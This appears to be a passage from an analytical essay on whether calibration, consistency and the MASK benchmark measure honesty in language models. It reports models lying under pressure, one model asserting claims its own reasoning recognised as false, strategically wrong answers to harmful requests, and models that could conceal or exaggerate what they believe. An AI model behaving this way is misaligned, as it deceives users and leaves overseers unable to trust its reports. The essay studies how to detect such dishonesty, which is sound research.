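The first premise doesn't distinguish between two senses of honesty. Honesty can mean asserting only what one believes, which requires a model to report its own estimate of its chances of being right, even if that estimate is bad. It can also include knowing one's limits, which requires the estimate to be good as well. Calibration can't test these requirements separately, because it compares the model's stated confidence with its results and doesn't measure any internal estimate the model may have.

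Calibration error does not distinguish a model that is sincerely overconfident from one that exaggerates. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and report 95% confidence. If one has an internal estimate of 95% and the other has an internal estimate of 60%, their calibration errors are still identical. A model that misreports its confidence can even be perfectly calibrated. If it is right 70% of the time, internally estimates 50% and reports 70%, its calibration error is zero, although it overstates its own estimate every time.

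The second premise is also doubtful. Kumaran found that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, and it may sometimes be little more than a stock phrase.

### Four cases

A sincere but overconfident model has poor self-knowledge, but it isn't lying. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a human example, in which a caller makes an honest but untrue report of a bribe because paranoia has convinced him it happened. Sincerity is a weaker excuse for someone who has seen that only 60% of her "95% sure" answers are right. If she keeps saying 95%, she is at best careless.

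The opposite case is a calibrated model that lies when it has a reason to. Calibration tests rarely give it a reason, so it could pass them all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes something similar. On AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model answers from memory, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than every other Claude model except Mythos 5. Yet when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) steered it, it was more willing than other recent Claude models to write things that contradicted its stated beliefs, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model recognised the claims as false but went along with them, partly because it judged that they would do little harm. AA-Omniscience doesn't record confidence figures, so this is not a direct test of calibration, but it shows that a model can do well on factual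 questions and still assert things it has identified as false.

A third model says in every conversation that Sydney is the capital of Australia, never changes its confidence and stands by its answer when challenged. Its self-consistency scores are the same whether it has learned a mistake and is honestly wrong, or has the right answer and is lying because its training taught it to conceal that answer.

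The last model starts at 90% confidence, finds an arithmetic error during the review and drops to 20%. The third premise fails here because the model had different information when it gave each figure. Sticking to 90% would have been less honest. Inconsistency can count against honesty only if the model learned nothing relevant between the two reports. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues met this condition by moving the same answer from the user's turn to the assistant's. At least one of the resulting figures must be inaccurate, but a bias towards the model's own answers explains the difference as well as deceit would.

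### Comparing statements with beliefs

Detecting a lie requires comparing what a model asserts with what it believes. Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark (March 2025) to do this. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true.

MASK has 1,500 scenarios, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In one conversation, the model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. In other conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply. Software then scores honesty by comparing the claim made under pressure with the neutral answer, and accuracy by comparing the neutral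 answer with the truth.

Ren and colleagues tried to rule out the fourth case by leaving out prompts that cite new evidence, because such prompts might change the model's belief and make a different answer reasonable.

Among the ten of the 30 tested models with listed lying rates, the rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

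The scoring probably explains part of the second correlation, because MASK never counts a model without a stable belief as lying. Suppose a small model has stable beliefs about 50 of 100 facts and a large one about 90, and each lies about half of those. The small model's honesty score is 75% and the large one's is 55%, although both lie at the same rate when they have a stable belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often. It is safer to conclude that larger models know more but are not more honest.

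A normalised score, which counts only the cases with an identifiable belief, removes this distortion. In the example, both models score 50% on it. Under the ordinary score, a model can look more honest by being less consistent.

Two checks support MASK's labels. On 150 examples, hand labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question that removed the pressure to lie, and its admissions and denials of lying matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. But this follow-up resembles the neutral questions used to establish the model's belief, so it is weaker support than it seems. A model may recognise a statement as false afterwards without having considered its truth when writing it.

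MASK is itself a test of self-consistency, so it can't detect a lie that a model tells in every conversation. If the model that conceals the capital also says "Sydney" in the neutral conversations, MASK records Sydney as the model's belief and classifies the model as honest but inaccurate.

MASK also provides little evidence about answers a model is unsure of, which is where confidence figures matter most. A model that answers Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time gives the same answer in three independent samples only 37% of the time, so MASK will usually classify it as having no belief.

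### Newer MASK results

Honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private scenarios, now range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with step-by-step reasoning turned on. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model, a model built for programming, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

These scores count responses as honest when the model is evasive or has no belief to report. Scale Labs puts the share of such responses at roughly 25% to 35%, so a model that scores 96% may have plainly stated its belief in as few as 61% of cases.

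Reasoning doesn't reliably raise honesty scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% on the leaderboard with reasoning and 72.3% without it, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 46.8% with high reasoning effort and 49.7% with low, a difference within the margins of error. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study with the same design, which also found that neither model size nor stronger reasoning guarantees honesty.

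Newer models do not always score higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, has a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran this test itself, on the public scenarios.

Researchers can also change a model's honesty score without teaching it any facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by altering its activations as it wrote, so ignorance probably didn't cause most of the original failures.

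It is less clear that MASK measures a general trait. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models respond to harmful requests with answers that look helpful but are deliberately wrong. Across nine models, the correlation between this rate and MASK's lying rate was −0.27, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.67 to be significant, so the two kinds of dishonesty could still be related.

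*Lies We Can See* (2026) likewise found no significant relationship between the MASK scores of 12 models and how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. The rules of such a game require the impostor to deceive, and winning takes skill at it. A model could be very good at deceiving in a game and still refuse to mislead a user.

### Is consistency always good?

Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) included consistency in their definition of honesty because they think an honest model should not waver under irrelevant conditions. Their benchmark, *BEHONEST*, tested nine models, all now old, on self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency. Some of its tests fit that idea of consistency well, such as one that changes only the spacing, punctuation or capitals in a prompt and checks whether accuracy changes.

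Two other tests are harder to justify. In one, the model answers a question and then says whether its answer is reasonable. The score is the share of answers it endorses, right or wrong. In the other, the user asks "Are you sure?", suggests a randomly chosen wrong answer and tells the model to answer again. The model scores by keeping its original choice, even if that choice was wrong.

Chern and colleagues' consistency score falls when a model catches its own mistakes. In the error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B endorsed about 91% of its answers, including most of its wrong ones. If it had rejected every wrong answer, it would have endorsed only 74% and received a lower consistency score.

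Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, propose that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. They reason, as is usual for measures of answer agreement, that varying answers are a sign of missing knowledge.

To measure this, they turn each of a model's answers into 20 multiple-choice questions. Each one offers the original answer, three alternatives and "unsure". Consistency is the share of the 20 in which the model picks its original answer again. For facts that the model should have met in training, the overall score is

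net consistently correct rate = (share right × consistency when right) − (share wrong × consistency when wrong)

For example, a model that is right on 60% of questions, with a consistency of 0.9, and wrong on 30%, with a consistency of 0.8, scores (0.6 × 0.9) − (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.30. If its consistency when wrong falls to 0.4, its score rises to 0.42, although it gives just as many wrong answers.

The two standards agree about right answers but conflict about wrong ones. The model that always answers Sydney gets full marks from Chern and colleagues for sticking to its answer, and the worst possible mark on that question from Zheng and colleagues. The standards partly measure different things. Zheng and colleagues want to know whether a model is a reliable source of facts, and a steady error is the most misleading kind. In a test of sincerity, there is reason to prefer steady answers, even false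 ones, because without them there is no belief to compare a statement with.

Few models meet the second standard in practice. Across 26 models, those that were more consistent on right answers also tended to be more consistent on wrong ones, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.81 depending on the prompt. Larger models were more consistent even when wrong. This looks more like a general tendency to be consistent than an ability to be consistent only when right.

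A model can't adopt the second standard as a rule of conduct either. To vary its answers only when it is wrong, it would have to know when it is wrong, and then it should correct itself or abstain. Varying the answer also doesn't help an ordinary user, who asks once and sees a single confident reply. It would be more honest for the model to tell every user that it isn't sure whether the capital is Canberra or Sydney. The model's account of what it knows should stay the same across conversations, including when it is unsure.

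### The case for calibration as part of honesty

Defenders of calibration can accept that an overconfident model need not be lying, because they hold that honesty requires more than sincerity. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern et al., 2023) follows Confucius in defining an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits to those it doesn't. It treats calibration as a finer-grained version of this, in which the model also conveys how sure it is. As in Li and colleagues' account, honesty requires both self-knowledge and faithful expression. Sincerity alone is a low standard, since a model that never checks itself could sincerely claim 99% confidence in everything.

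A model's wording must also convey its confidence accurately to the user. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still deceive through its wording. For example, a model might give a 40% probability that invasions by the "Sea Peoples" caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations and 30% that climate change did, but write as though invasion were the established cause. Calling this a lie assumes an intent that the probabilities don't show, but the mismatch is still a good reason for researchers to examine a model's ordinary answers as well as the probabilities it states when asked.

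The reply to this defence is that judging honesty requires comparing a model's report with its belief, and a confidence score may not reveal that belief. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see what a model knows, so they infer it from whether its answers are right. They give a model credit for declining questions that it previously got wrong and deduct credit for declining those it got right. If a model knew an answer but deliberately gave a false one, their method would classify the answer as unknown to it. If the model then falsely claimed not to know, its honesty score would go up.

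It is also unclear what kind of belief a question asks for. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that someone who is unsure can take a question as a request for a settled belief, a probability or a best guess. A model that gives Sydney 40%, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 25% could sincerely name Sydney as its best guess without believing that Sydney is the capital. If it later said "probably not Sydney", it would not be contradicting itself, because it gives a 60% chance that the capital is another city.

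Rewarding calibration can even discourage honest reporting. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that ECE and several related measures never give a better score to a forecaster who reports her real probabilities than to one who reports their average for every answer. Suppose a forecaster knows that ten answers each have a 90% chance of being right and ten others a 50% chance. By luck, eight of the first ten and six of the second are right. If she states 90% and 50%, her ECE is 0.10. If she hides the difference between the groups by stating 70% for all 20, her ECE improves to 0, because 14 of the 20 are right.

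The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, because stating one's real probabilities gives the best expected score. Developers who want candid probabilities should therefore reward models using a score of this kind. A good Brier score still doesn't prove that a model is sincere, since a model can learn to produce useful probabilities that aren't based on anything that deserves to be called a belief.

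### What each measure bears on

| Measure | What it compares | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | Answers with the truth | Accuracy |
| ECE and Brier score | Stated confidence with the truth | Self-knowledge, provided the figures are sincere; the Brier score also depends on accuracy |
| AUROC | Confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones | Self-knowledge, or a shared sense of difficulty |
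| Confidence revision | Confidence before answering with confidence after review | Self-knowledge, but only alongside the grades |
| Answer agreement | Repeated answers with each other | How settled an answer is |
| Faithful calibration | Wording with answer agreement | Faithful expression |
| Confidence and choices | Stated confidence with bets, searches or abstentions | Sincerity, if poor control can't explain the mismatch |
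| MASK honesty score | A statement under pressure with neutral answers | Sincerity |

MASK tests factual claims, but a researcher could adapt it to test confidence. They would show a model a finished answer and ask for its confidence several times in neutral conversations. They would then ask again, giving the model a reason to exaggerate, such as an instruction to win a sale, but no new information about the answer. If the model's stated confidence rises from 60% to 90%, and about 60% of such answers are right, then the model could give an accurate figure but gave a less accurate one when it had a reason to exaggerate, which calibration alone could not have shown.

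The test would need a control prompt that assigns a role without any incentive, because models change their confidence to suit a role. Even with that control, the test would miss a model that had learned in training to exaggerate in every conversation. To catch that model, the researcher would need evidence other than its statements, such as a probe of its activations. The researcher would also have to show that the probe detects the model's own estimate and not just the difficulty of the question.
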